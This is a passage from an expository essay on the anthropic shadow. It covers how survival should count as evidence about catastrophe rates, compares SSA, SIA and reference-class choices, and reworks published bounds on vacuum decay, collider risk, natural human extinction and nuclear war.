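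The case for correcting the estimate upwards rests entirely on the middle row. Survivors at a rate of 1/2 typically find about one eruption in eleven periods, while survivors at a rate of 1/11 usually find none, so one eruption in a survivor's record is evidence for the higher rate. Thomas accepts this and adds that the evidence grows stronger as the record gets longer. However, the evidence from survival grows faster. With 22 periods and two eruptions, the count favours 1/2 by about 15 to 1, but survival favours 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1. The combined evidence then favours 1/11 by over 5,000 to 1, up from 72 to 1.

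Thomas therefore calls the shadow argument a form of *base-rate neglect*, the mistake of evaluating evidence without considering how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. His example is a medical test that comes out negative for fewer than 1% of people who have the disease, so a negative result is strong evidence of health. But if a patient's symptoms had already made the disease 99.9% likely, she would still be about 91% likely to have it after a negative result, assuming that the test misses 1% of cases and healthy people always test negative.

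Jack makes the same mistake if he starts with even odds and looks only at the middle row. He already knew that Earth had survived eleven periods, so the odds were 281 to 1 in favor of the lower rate before he counted any eruptions. Counting the eruptions lowers the odds to 72 to 1.

Jack can also learn the facts in the other order. The count of one eruption in eleven periods alone favours a rate of 1/11 by 72 to 1. He then learns that the eruption was not fatal, which had a probability of 0.1 at either rate, so the odds do not change.

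Counting planets shows why survivors' pasts can be unusually quiet without making their estimates of the eruption rate too low. If a million planets have an eruption rate of 1/2 per period and another million have a rate of 1/11, about 1,400 of the first group still have observers after eleven periods, with an average of one eruption each instead of the 5.5 that their rate implies. About 391,000 of the second group still have observers, with an average of 0.11 eruptions instead of one. Survivors at both rates have had fewer eruptions than they should expect over the next eleven periods.

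Among the planets whose observers find exactly one eruption, about 540 have the higher rate and 38,600 have the lower rate of 1/11. An observer who finds one eruption and concludes that the rate is 1/11 will therefore be right about 98.6% of the time. This figure depends on the initial mix of planets. If those with the higher rate had outnumbered the others by 72 to 1, the two rates would be equally likely for an observer who finds one eruption.

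The disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose Jack and Jill both start out thinking the two rates equally probable, but Jack ignores the first row of the table and Jill uses all of it. From the same records, Jill will put the chance of an eruption in the next period at about 10%, and Jack will put it at about 42%.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to catastrophes that nobody survives, for which Ćirković and colleagues said that historical estimates deserve no confidence. If Q is zero, Jack is bound to find no eruptions in his past. Thomas thinks Jack should still be confident that P is close to zero, just as he would be confident that a coin rarely lands heads if it had landed tails a thousand times in a row. An estimate of zero is probably slightly too low, but only because the true rate can't be below zero. If every rate was equally probable at first, then after eleven periods without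 an eruption, the chance of one in the next period is 1/13.

The charge of base-rate neglect applies to someone who forgets that survival was unlikely if catastrophes were frequent. It does not settle the matter by itself, because someone might leave this fact out on principle. Thomas acknowledges that his charge depends on first showing that Jack may reason as Jill does.

### The blue sky and the second shot

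A forum essay made much the same objection before Thomas did. It imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. If the sky is still blue after a million years, people will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But they would be wrong to raise their estimate of the rate, because a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly. The blue sky corresponds to Gemma's silence. Defenders of the anthropic shadow must explain why being alive differs from seeing a blue sky.

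One commenter tried to do so with an analogy. If an outsider promises to show you a world with a blue sky and keeps drawing worlds until one turns up, you should take the blue sky for granted and correct for it. The commenter said living observers are in the same position, because they will never see a world in which they do not exist. The essay's author replied that only the repeated drawing justifies the correction, and that nothing like it need have happened in our case, especially if there is only one world. The outsider resembles David looking for centenarians, whereas nobody would have drawn another planet to replace a lone Earth that had lost its observers.

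The two also disagreed about a version of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1000 and one that fires once in 1000, pulls the trigger and survives. The essayist thought it obvious that the player had probably picked the safer gun. The commenter thought it equally obvious that the player had learned nothing, and warned against trusting intuitions about probability.

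The author therefore asked what the player should do if forced to play again. Someone who has learned nothing from surviving the first shot has no reason to prefer either gun, and would switch for a trivial reward. But a player who plans to switch is certain to fire the dangerous gun once, so the chance of surviving both rounds is about one in 1000, compared with about one in two for a player who plans to keep the same gun. Similarly, the author argued, if a neighbouring planet and our own had very different catastrophe rates and we did not know which was safer, our quiet past would be a good reason to stay here.

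This is a better argument than the appeal to intuition, because it shows what the player would lose by refusing to learn. It assumes that the player minds dying in the second round. An agent that ignored its own death when choosing would see no difference between the two plans. Anyone else would struggle to explain why they treat survival as certain when interpreting the first shot but uncertain when choosing the second. The commenter came to think this combination was incoherent and later withdrew the original objection.

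The commenter also gave a more technical reason why conditioning on survival is appealing. Probabilities should sum to one, but the probabilities of the outcomes a person could live to observe sum to less than one. Dividing each by their total makes them sum to one. But when hypotheses differ in how likely they make survival, their totals differ too, and dividing each hypothesis's probabilities by its own total removes that difference.

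Another commenter raised the case of many planets, which the single-planet examples leave open. The fact that life arose on Earth does not seem to show that life arises easily, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where it did. That reasoning is most persuasive if there are a great many planets, since some will then have observers even if each had only a small chance of producing them. The same could be true of surviving catastrophes. The essay's author accepted that the anthropic shadow might return in such a universe, but only if people treat themselves as drawn from observers who live at the same point in their planets' histories.

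## How the answer depends on which observers one counts

If only one planet in a universe has observers and a catastrophe kills them, nobody is left to ask about catastrophes. When many planets have observers, somebody is likely to survive even if the danger is great. A small model shows when this difference matters. A universe contains some number of planets, each with one early observer. A catastrophe then threatens each planet separately, and every planet that survives also has one late observer. In a safe universe all the planets survive, while in a deadly universe each has a 0.01 chance of surviving. The two kinds are equally probable beforehand. An agent learns that it is a late observer. What odds should it give that its universe is safe rather than deadly?

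### A model with early and late observers

If a universe has a million planets, it has a million early observers whether it is safe or deadly. It has a million late observers if it is safe and about 10,000 if it is deadly.

SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers in the agent's position. There are a million late observers if the universe is safe and 10,000 if it is not, so the odds are 100 to 1 for safe. The full update gives the same odds, because any given planet is 100 times as likely to survive in a safe universe.

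SSA treats the agent as a random member of its reference class, so the answer depends on the class. If the class contains everyone, half its members are late in a safe universe and about one in 101 in a deadly one, so the odds are about 50 to 1 in favor of the safe universe. If it contains only late observers, a random member is certain to be late in either universe, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the agent learns nothing from having survived, as the anthropic shadow argument requires.

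The late-only class does not have this effect when there is only one planet. If the universe is deadly, there is a 99% chance that nobody belongs to the class, so the existence of a late observer favours a safe universe over a deadly one by 100 to 1. Bostrom notes that the same holds for the origin of intelligent life. Our existence counts against the hypothesis that such life is very improbable only if that hypothesis made it unlikely to evolve anywhere.

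The table gives the odds for safe against deadly as the number of planets grows.

| Planets | SIA | SSA, all observers | SSA, late observers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 100 | 100 to 1 | 51 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The last column is 1/(1 − 0.99^N), where 1 − 0.99^N is the chance that at least one of N planets survives in a deadly universe. The shadow therefore arises only when the class of observers is narrow and the world is large enough that there are almost certainly survivors somewhere.

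Knowing which planet it is on makes no difference to the agent's conclusion. Planet 7, for example, is 100 times as likely to survive in a safe universe as in a deadly one. But a deadly universe has only 10,000 late observers instead of a million, so if planet 7 survives, a random late observer is 100 times as likely to be the one on it, and the two factors cancel. On a lone planet there are no other late observers, so nothing offsets the evidence from survival.

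The shadow also arises only if the danger is the same everywhere. Suppose that every universe has equal numbers of safe and deadly planets, and the agent does not know which kind it is on. Late observers on safe planets then outnumber those on deadly planets by 100 to 1, so even if the agent counts only late observers, the odds are 100 to 1 that its planet is safe. Insofar as the risk of eruptions depends on a planet's own geology, our survival is evidence about the Earth however many other planets there are. The stability of empty space is a better candidate for a shadow, since it presumably does not vary from planet to planet. But vacuum decay would destroy far more than one planet, and *Against Anthropic Shadow* notes that the argument would then require a very large number of universes with observers.

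### The Cold War in a single world

Jessica Taylor at first assumed that SSA would support the shadow in a universe with only one inhabited world, but she changed her mind when she did the calculation in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. Her example of the shadow is the claim that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war.

In her model, a cold war has a 99% chance of causing extinction if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. The risk is equally likely to be high or low, and a cold war is equally likely to happen or not. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after that time unless humanity has died out. An observer learns that a cold war has happened and that she lives after it.

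The two remaining possibilities are a high-risk world that survived its cold war, with a prior probability of 1/4 × 1%, and a low-risk world that survived, with a prior probability of 1/4 × 90%. Both contain two billion people, half of whom live after the cold war, so SSA leaves the odds at 90 to 1 for low risk. SIA gives the same odds because it adds equal weight to worlds with equal populations.

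The two rules differ only before the observer learns when she lives. Until then, SSA gives high risk a probability of 50%, while SIA gives it 43.6% because extinction is more common in high-risk worlds and leaves them with fewer people. Taylor infers that SSA and SIA disagree only when the possibilities still open to the observer have different populations.

By that test they should disagree in the model with a million planets, where a safe universe has almost twice as many observers as a deadly one. Taylor says that adding worlds tends to move the results towards those of SIA. That is true if the worlds differ in their level of risk, as in her first example, which had 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk worlds in one universe. If they all share one unknown level of risk, adding worlds moves SSA away from SIA, from 100 to 1 down to 50 to 1.

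Taylor also reports an objection from Michael Vassar that does not depend on the choice between SSA and SIA. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. If the risk of nuclear war were high, most people might therefore live after the first one. We should then expect to find traces of a nuclear war in our past, but we find none.

### Who belongs in the class

In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden raised the possibility that the drop from 100:1 to 50:1 might be a weak form of the shadow. He imagined two planets that face the same risk, either 1/2 or 1/10. An observer who finds that her planet has survived should give the higher risk a probability of 0.385 under SSA and 0.357 under SIA.

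Another participant, Trammell, traced the difference to the *doomsday argument*, which uses SSA to infer from one's early place in history that relatively few people will ever live. In the model with a million planets, half of all observers are early if the universe is safe, and 99% are early if it is deadly. Under SSA, an early observer should therefore favour deadly by about 2 to 1, before any catastrophe has happened. Survival then shifts the odds towards safe by the usual factor of 100, so the late observer favours safe by about 50 to 1. A late observer updates on survival by the same factor under SSA as under SIA, but starts from more pessimistic odds.

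The size of this effect depends on who else is in the class. Let *b* be the number of members per planet whose existence does not depend on the catastrophe. With a very large number of planets, the odds for safe are:

100 × (*b* + 0.01) ÷ (*b* + 1)

With only late observers in the class, *b* is 0 and the odds are 1 to 1. Including the early observers makes *b* equal to 1 and the odds 50 to 1. With ten early observers per planet, the odds are 91 to 1, and they approach 100 to 1 as *b* grows. The shadow therefore depends on excluding nearly everyone whose existence was not at risk. A class of only late observers would also give 50 to 1 if every threatened planet had a safe neighbour, like Thomas's Mars, with one late observer of its own.

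Trammell described a rule that would produce the shadow even on a single planet. Someone following it picks a time, considers only the worlds in which someone is alive then, and keeps the original odds between safe and deadly. He doubted that anyone endorses this rule. Finnveden suggested that it might amount to SSA with a reference class of people at the same stage of their civilisation's history, and Trammell agreed that it might. On a single planet, however, SSA with that class gives 100 to 1, while Trammell's rule gives 1 to 1. Finnveden thought the class was strange to assume, and from a quick look through the 2010 paper on the anthropic shadow, he did not think the paper argued for it.

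A class that changes with time can also require an observer to ignore advice whose reasoning he accepts. Suppose an early observer on planet 7 leaves a letter for whoever comes later. She knows that her planet is 100 times as likely to survive in a safe universe as in a deadly one, and under the time-bound rule she considers the two equally likely. So she writes, "If anyone reads this, the odds are 100 to 1 that the universe is safe." The late observer who finds the letter accepts her reasoning and knows that the planet has survived. Yet under the same rule he must ignore her advice, because he belongs to a different class.

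Will Howard, another participant, tried to defend something like the late-only class with a game. In each round, the player draws a ball from a jar and is eliminated if it is red. After an unknown number of rounds, a surviving player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Howard argued that only players who have never drawn a red ball face this choice, so they should ignore their past draws and rely on their initial estimate of the proportion of red balls. He later realised that jars with fewer red balls leave more survivors. He simulated the game, and as far as he could tell, the ordinary Bayesian strategy did best.

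A defender of the shadow could still accept these consequences. SSA and SIA also have strange implications, as Taylor acknowledges. But she asks anyone who still believes in the shadow to state their rule precisely enough to apply it to other cases, so that all its drawbacks become clear.

### Matching belief to known chances

The choice of class matters only to someone who reasons as if they were a random observer. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, starts instead from the philosopher David Lewis's principle that a person's confidence in a claim should usually match its known chance. For example, someone who knows only that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. Thomas applies the principle to people who know their place in the world, meaning that each possible world contains at most one person, at one time, whom they could be.

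Suppose a fair coin decided whether the universe would be safe or deadly, and the agent knows it is the late observer on planet 7. Given that planet 7 survived, the agent should give odds of 100 to 1 that the universe is safe, a probability of 100/101, however many other planets there are and whoever lives on them.

Thomas extends this to people who do not know exactly where they are. His test case is Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday knowing that a fair coin will decide how often she wakes. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, loses her memory of it and wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes, it could be heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she then learned that it was Monday, she would know where she was and should give heads a probability of 1/2, so the two Monday possibilities must be equally likely. If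 she instead ruled out tails and Monday, she would again have one possible location for each result of the coin, so heads and Monday must be as likely as tails and Tuesday. Each of the three therefore has probability 1/3.

In general, the probability that I am in a safe universe, given that I am a late observer, is the expected number of late observers in safe universes divided by the expected number in all universes. With a million planets, this again gives odds of 100 to 1.

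Thomas's rule and SSA give different odds before one knows anything about who one is. In the model, SSA with everyone in the reference class starts with even odds between a safe and a deadly universe. Thomas's rule starts at about 2 to 1 for safe, since a safe universe has two million observers and a deadly one about 1.01 million. Learning that one is a late observer multiplies the odds for safe by about 50 under either approach.

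The conflict is sharper in larger examples. Thomas imagines that a chance process is equally likely to produce 100 billion people or 100 quadrillion in total, and that I learn I am the 70 billionth. If I began with even odds and thought of myself as a random person, I should now favour the smaller total by a million to one. Thomas says I should be 50% confident of each. This implies that I should have favoured the larger total by a million to one before I knew my place in the order. As with Jacob's coin, he thinks it matters little what someone who doesn't yet know their place should believe.

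SIA gives the same numbers, but its usual justification is that my existence is evidence for a large population. In one story used to support it, people are chosen at random from a stock of possible people, so each is more likely to be chosen for a world with more people. Thomas finds this hard to take seriously. He adds that if I can be certain that I exist without looking at the world, my existence is not evidence for anything.

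Thomas's own view has a difficulty with very large universes, which may contain distant duplicates of us and our surroundings. Nobody could then be sure which copy they were, and the rule would favour theories that predict more copies. Thomas accepts this result too. In the catastrophe model, duplicates do not bring back the anthropic shadow, because more copies survive if the universe is safe. But a theory could gain enormous support merely from predicting a larger universe, and many people find that as hard to believe as the doomsday argument.

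The principle is also about chances, and the stability of empty space may never have been a matter of chance. For such questions, Thomas suggests reading "equally likely beforehand" as the judgement of someone who already knows who they are. On that reading, survival still favours the safe hypothesis by 100 to 1. *Against Self-Location* (2024) takes a more radical position, arguing that purely self-locating beliefs are not objective enough to be used in science the way ordinary probabilities are. If that is correct, the choice of a reference class is a poor basis for estimating natural risk.

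### Whether survival hides a breaking point

Turchin, writing with two anonymous coauthors, defends a different use of the shadow. He accepts that its effect on natural risks may not matter much in practice. If a sterilising catastrophe has a half-life of 100 million years, the Earth had about one chance in 35 trillion of escaping one for 4.5 billion years. But we could expect about another 100 million years, enough time to settle other planets. He worries about *anthropic fragility*, in which a catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could trigger it. He compares the Earth to an overinflated balloon that has not yet burst.

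The main danger Turchin has in mind is a runaway greenhouse effect. Simulations suggest that a planet like the Earth could settle into a much hotter state, with a mean temperature around 57 °C. If the Earth had done so in the past, we would not be here, so he argues that we cannot tell from the climate record how close the tipping point is.

He considers the objection that observers are more likely to find themselves in safer worlds. In one of his replies, 10,000 planets each have a 0.01 chance of survival and another ten are certain to survive. About 100 of the dangerous planets survive, along with the ten safe ones, so a survivor is probably on a dangerous planet. That conclusion is correct, but it comes from an ordinary full update, in which survival reduces the odds of being on a dangerous planet from 1,000 to 1 to 10 to 1. The remaining risk comes from the assumption that safe planets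 are rare.

Turchin's definition of an observer comes closer to producing a real shadow. He counts only people who can understand the idea of the anthropic shadow, and says they have existed in significant numbers for only about 50 years. He combines this late-only class with a universe, or many universes, large enough to contain survivors. His argument therefore meets both requirements for a shadow, but the objections to such a narrow class also apply to it.

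To see how much of the argument depends on the shadow, consider a balloon that will burst at some whole number of units of pressure from 1 to 100, each equally likely. Someone pumps it up to 40 units and it holds. The breaking point must now be between 41 and 100, so its expected value has risen from 50.5 to 70.5. But the expected distance to it has fallen from 50.5 units to 30.5, and the chance that the next unit bursts the balloon has risen from 1/100 to 1/60.

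An onlooker whose life did not depend on the balloon would reach the same figures. So would someone living inside it, with or without within-hypothesis conditioning, because survival up to 40 units was certain if the breaking point was above 40 and impossible otherwise. This kind of fragility depends on a threshold, and it can exist even if catastrophes have been rare. Thomas's argument that observed frequencies are reliable does not rule it out, since a record of pressures up to 40 cannot show what will happen at 60.

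Turchin does make a claim about rates when he discusses past warming. About 55 million years ago, global temperatures rose by some 8 °C and later returned to normal. Turchin suggests that this episode may have had a 99% chance of becoming a runaway greenhouse, and that we see only the history in which it did not. This hypothesis corresponds to the model's deadly universe, with a 0.01 chance of survival. Our survival favours the alternative, that the episode was harmless, by 100 to 1, unless one adopts the late-only class in a large world.

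The same problem affects Turchin's estimate of the tipping point. On what he calls the naive view, it lies between 15 and 45 °C above present temperatures. He thinks the shadow may have reduced the Earth's life expectancy by a factor of about ten, so he divides these figures by ten and gets 1.5 to 4.5 °C. This assumes that the shadow is real and that a margin measured in degrees shrinks in proportion to a life expectancy measured in years. He gives little reason to accept the second assumption.

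Turchin's other reasons for concern do not depend on the anthropic shadow. Carbon dioxide levels are rising faster than in the past, the Sun is brighter, and by some estimates the sea floor holds ten times as much frozen methane as it did before the warming 55 million years ago. Any of these could make past warming a poor guide to what would happen now. Turchin reports published estimates that runaway warming would require a carbon dioxide concentration of between 3,360 and 30,000 parts per million, against about 1,000 by 2100 in the worst case considered by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He replies that climate models rely on data from a planet that happened to survive. The stronger reply is that those data come from a planet with less methane and slower warming, which would be true even if no observer's existence had depended on the outcome.

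## Estimates of natural extinction and doomsday rates

The dispute over survival matters in practice only if it changes risk estimates by more than their other uncertainties do. Two published calculations allow a direct test, because each includes a correction for survival and Thomas has redone both without it. One bounds the rate of events that would sterilise a planet, and the other bounds the natural extinction rate of humans.

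### Sterilising events and the age of the Earth

Life on Earth has lasted for nearly 4 billion years. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom argue that this does not rule out a universe in which vacuum decay sterilises a typical region every 10,000 years, since any observers would find themselves in a region that had survived. Updating fully on this survival does rule it out for practical purposes, because a region in such a universe would have only an e^(−400,000) chance of lasting 4 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom set this evidence aside and look for facts that observers could have found to be different.

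For most hazards, they look at objects whose destruction would not have harmed the Earth. If one of the planets from Mercury to Neptune had collapsed into a black hole, astronomers would still detect its mass from its pull on the others. Some planets around other stars partly block their star's light as they pass in front of it, so those planets have not collapsed. Many stars have also survived for more than 10 billion years. None of these checks works for vacuum decay, because it would arrive without warning.

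For vacuum decay they use the Earth's formation date. Observers must live on an intact planet whatever the rate of decay, but that planet need not have formed late. Suppose decay strikes a typical region once every billion years. A region must last 5 billion years after the Big Bang for a planet to form in it then, and the Earth's region had to last 9.1 billion. The earlier planet's region is about 60 times (e^4.1) as likely to survive until its planet forms. If decay were that frequent, most observers would therefore live on planets much older than ours.

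Let τ be the average time between events and f(t) the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, which Tegmark and Bostrom take from simulations. Among planets with observers, the share that formed at time t is proportional to:

f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

A planet must also survive while observers evolve on it. The probability of surviving this period is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels when the shares are rescaled to sum to one. The calculation therefore doesn't require knowing how long intelligence usually takes to evolve.

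If τ were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore reject such values at 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence the limit is 1.1 billion years, which they round to a maximum of one event per billion years. These percentages measure how surprising the Earth's formation date would be at a given τ. The probability that τ exceeds the limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on one's prior.

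In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent objects that the argument fails for most hazards. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, early- and late-forming planets have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years, so the formation date is no evidence about the rate. The factor e^(−t/τ) belongs in the formula only if an earlier catastrophe would have stopped the planet from forming. Asteroid impacts do not meet this condition, because they cannot sterilise a planet before it forms. Black holes probably do not either, because one that arrived before the solar system formed would probably not have stayed nearby.

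Vacuum decay meets Kent's condition, since no planet could form in a region it had already destroyed. It is also the only hazard for which Tegmark and Bostrom need the formation date. The objection defeats their general claim that frequent catastrophes would make civilisations arise early, but it does not affect their bound on vacuum decay.

Thomas objects to the correction itself. The calculation conditions within each hypothesis, because it assumes for every value of τ that observers evolved and treats only the Earth's late formation as further evidence. The complete evidence is that our region has stayed intact for 13.7 billion years, that the Earth formed after about 9.1 billion of them, and that observers took roughly another 4.5 billion to appear. If the times needed for planets to form and observers to evolve do not depend on τ, they contribute only a constant factor to the likelihood.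 The likelihood is then proportional to e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years, and this factor falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5.

The other plain limits in this table follow from the same formula.

| Confidence | Shortest τ allowed by the formation date (billion years) | Shortest τ allowed by plain survival (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 2.0 |

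The correction weakens the bound by a little less than a factor of two. Kent's point also affects the plain method, because the relevant record for a hazard that can strike only an existing planet is the Earth's 4.6 billion years. That record gives a 95% limit of about 1.5 billion years.

Tegmark and Bostrom also report a suggestion from the astronomer Jordi Miralda-Escudé that would tighten their bound. If vacuum decay starts at random points in space and time, the danger to us depends on the volume of space-time from which it could have reached us by now. For most of cosmic history, that volume grew as the fourth power of time. The chance of survival would then fall as e^(−(t/τ)^4), so late-forming planets would be even rarer if τ were short.

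### From cosmic rays to particle accelerators

The bound was partly meant to settle whether human experiments might destroy the Earth. Some people feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would do so before it opened at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists gave most attention to the "killer strangelet", a lump of hypothetical strange matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet. As with vacuum decay, they pointed to the natural collisions that cosmic rays cause.

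A safety review by Jaffe and colleagues suggested that nature would trigger these disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. Tegmark and Bostrom divided their limit of one event per billion years by a thousand and concluded that the yearly risk from accelerators was below 10^−12, which they called "reassuringly small".

Kent disputes both the division and the reassurance. On sufficiently conservative assumptions, the review's evidence shows only that the accelerator risk is less than a tenth of the natural one, which would make the bound 10^−10. Jaffe and colleagues thought those assumptions unlikely, but to justify 10^−12 they would have to show that the probability of the assumptions being true is much smaller than 10^−12. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make the general point in *Probing the Improbable* that when an expert calculates a tiny probability, the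 result is conditional on the argument being sound. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is wrong could matter more than the calculated probability.

Kent had already criticised similar reassurances in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). One group of physicists had used the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years to bound the chance that ten years of collisions at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth. Their revised bounds ranged from 2 × 10^−11 to 10^−5, depending on the assumptions. Another group used the observed rate of supernovae to obtain a main bound of 2 × 10^−8. With 6 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths could be as high as 120 under that bound and 60,000 under the weakest Moon bound.

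The second group had said its result showed that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But a risk of 2 × 10^−8 per decade adds up to one expected catastrophe over those 50 million decades. Kent reports that the first group, after his criticism, withdrew its claim that the bounds alone were reassuring. He calculates that a policy consistent with existing limits on radiation hazards would cap the yearly risk at about 10^−15, even if it placed no value on future generations.

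These are upper bounds, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be exactly zero. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against killer strangelets convincing, and the Moon group eventually based its case on them. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) lists several ways the empirical bounds could fail, but none of them affects the theoretical case. For accelerators, correcting for survival changes the bound by only a factor of two, whereas the choice of assumptions about collisions changes it by a factor of a hundred.

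### The survival of Homo sapiens

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the total risk from natural hazards. It bases the estimate on how long humans have existed, because adding up the known hazards would miss any that nobody has thought of. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The paper compares this likelihood with the likelihood at a very low yearly rate of 1 in 100 million.

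At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have been about a million times less likely to survive for 200,000 years than at the low rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider higher risks almost certainly ruled out. A less strict threshold, at which survival is ten times less likely, gives an upper bound of 1 in 87,000. Both bounds are lower if the record of human survival starts earlier.

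| Start of the record | Survival a million times less likely | Survival ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Early modern humans in Ethiopia, 200,000 years ago | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Fossil from Morocco, 315,000 years ago | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

If the rate varied, the same calculation bounds its average. But the bounds apply today only to hazards that have not become worse. They do not cover nuclear weapons, and they may not cover natural diseases, which modern travel could make more dangerous than they were for early humans.

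Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then ask whether humanity's long record of survival could be a selection effect. Early humans could not date fossils or estimate extinction rates. If a species needs a long time to develop these abilities, which the paper calls "observerhood", anyone who makes the estimate will find that their species has already survived a long time. The paper adds that the same issue would arise for a machine whose ability to make an estimate depended on the quantity it was estimating.

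To correct for this, they calculate the chance that humanity lasts at least 200,000 years, given that it survives long enough to produce observers. They try four models of how long that takes.

*A single chance event.* Observerhood has the same chance of arising each year, perhaps through a mutation that made complex language possible. If it takes 20,000 years on average, the strict bound barely changes, from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 13,700. If the event is extremely rare, the corrected likelihood approaches:

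(1 + μt) × e^(−μt)

At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the extra factor makes the observed record about 15 times as likely as before. But the exponential falls so steeply that raising the rate by a fifth cancels this increase. The strict bound therefore loosens to at most about 1 in 12,000, and the less strict one to roughly 1 in 50,000.

The limit exists because frequent extinction would leave only species that became observers early. Suppose a species takes a million years on average to produce observers, but goes extinct after a thousand years on average. Almost every species would die out first, and the few that succeeded would do so after about a thousand years, so their scientists would not find a fossil record of their own species going back 200,000 years, as ours does.

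A growing population might make cultural breakthroughs more frequent. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough grows in proportion to elapsed time, successful species in a similarly dangerous world still have a record of only about 2,000 years. A sharper rise can cause a serious bias, but for survivors to expect a record of about 200,000 years at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance would have to grow with roughly the thirteenth power of time.

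Observers might appear only after several chance steps in a row, such as the development of tools, language and writing. Two steps make little difference, but about sixteen would produce a misleadingly long record at the strict bound. With that many steps, as with the very sharp rise, the chance of observers appearing within 10,000 years would be less than one in a trillion.

If observers always take exactly w years to appear, the corrected likelihood is e^(−μ(t − w)), and only the time after those w years counts as evidence. With a wait of 190,000 years, the last 10,000 years would support a strict bound of only about 1 in 700 per year. With a wait of 200,000 years, the record would provide no evidence about the extinction rate.

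Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject as implausible the assumption that scientific observers take a fixed time to evolve. If extinction occurred once every 10,000 years on average, humanity would have had less than one chance in 200 million of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who accepts that humanity was that lucky should also accept that scientific observers might have evolved unusually fast. The archaeological record suggests that the timing varied a good deal. Art, ornaments and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some communities in Africa had art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago.

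Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary even with a fixed wait. It treats the fact that humans became observers as background knowledge, although that fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. It also leaves out that they have become observers already, rather than at some later date. With both facts included, the likelihood is:

(chance that observers arise within 200,000 years, given survival) × e^(−200,000μ)

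The first factor does not depend on μ, because natural extinction risk does not affect how fast a surviving species develops. All four models therefore give the original bounds.

He adds that we could only learn empirically that observers need a long time to develop. If biologists established that they need at least 190,000 years, they would also have shown that our ancestors survived that long. This would be good evidence that extinction is rare, even though no observer could have found a shorter history. Someone who rejects Thomas's argument can still accept a bound close to 1 in 14,000, unless they think observers take a nearly fixed time to develop.

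### Nuclear war since 1945

A record of about 80 years without nuclear war is far less informative than 200,000 years without extinction. By the same method, a constant yearly risk of 3% makes the record about ten times less likely than a negligible risk would. The yearly risk would have to be about 17% to make it a million times less likely. The record is therefore compatible with considerable danger, even without a correction for survival. It is still evidence of safety, as Stuart Armstrong argues in *Anthropics made easy?*, though five of the seven people he asked at or around an effective altruism conference got this wrong.

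In a podcast conversation quoted in the forum post *Nuclear war anthropics*, Julia Galef says she would have given many near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, about a 25% chance each of leading to war. But with so many incidents, the absence of war starts to look surprising, which makes her doubt her estimates. Toby Ord agrees that a large total suggests something is wrong with the estimates. The post's author asks why neither considers the anthropic shadow, which would also make the estimates seem reasonable individually but too high in total.

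Suppose there were ten independent incidents. If each had a 25% chance of causing war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 6%. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 90%. Someone who initially thought these two hypotheses equally likely should now favour the lower risk by 16 to 1. One reply to the post makes the same point by saying that if either a small miracle or a large one could have saved you, you should expect that it was the small one.

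The number of incidents still matters, because it shows how often the risk arises. Ten incidents in 80 years, each with a 1% chance of war, amount to a yearly risk of about 1 in 800. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* uses many worlds to argue that the historical record is misleading and that close calls make the nuclear threat more credible. Close calls can also make the threat more credible in a single world, if they reveal a danger that a record without them would have hidden.

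The forum post *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* reports that other fields have about 100 close calls for each disaster. It assumes that there were many more nuclear near misses than we know about, and concludes that war was very probable and our peaceful world is an unlikely one. The ratio alone does not support this. If each incident had a 1% chance of causing war, the chance of peace would still be 37% after 100 incidents, and would fall to 5% only after about 300. If someone found 300, the absence of war would be a reason to think that nuclear near misses lead to disaster less often than those in other fields.

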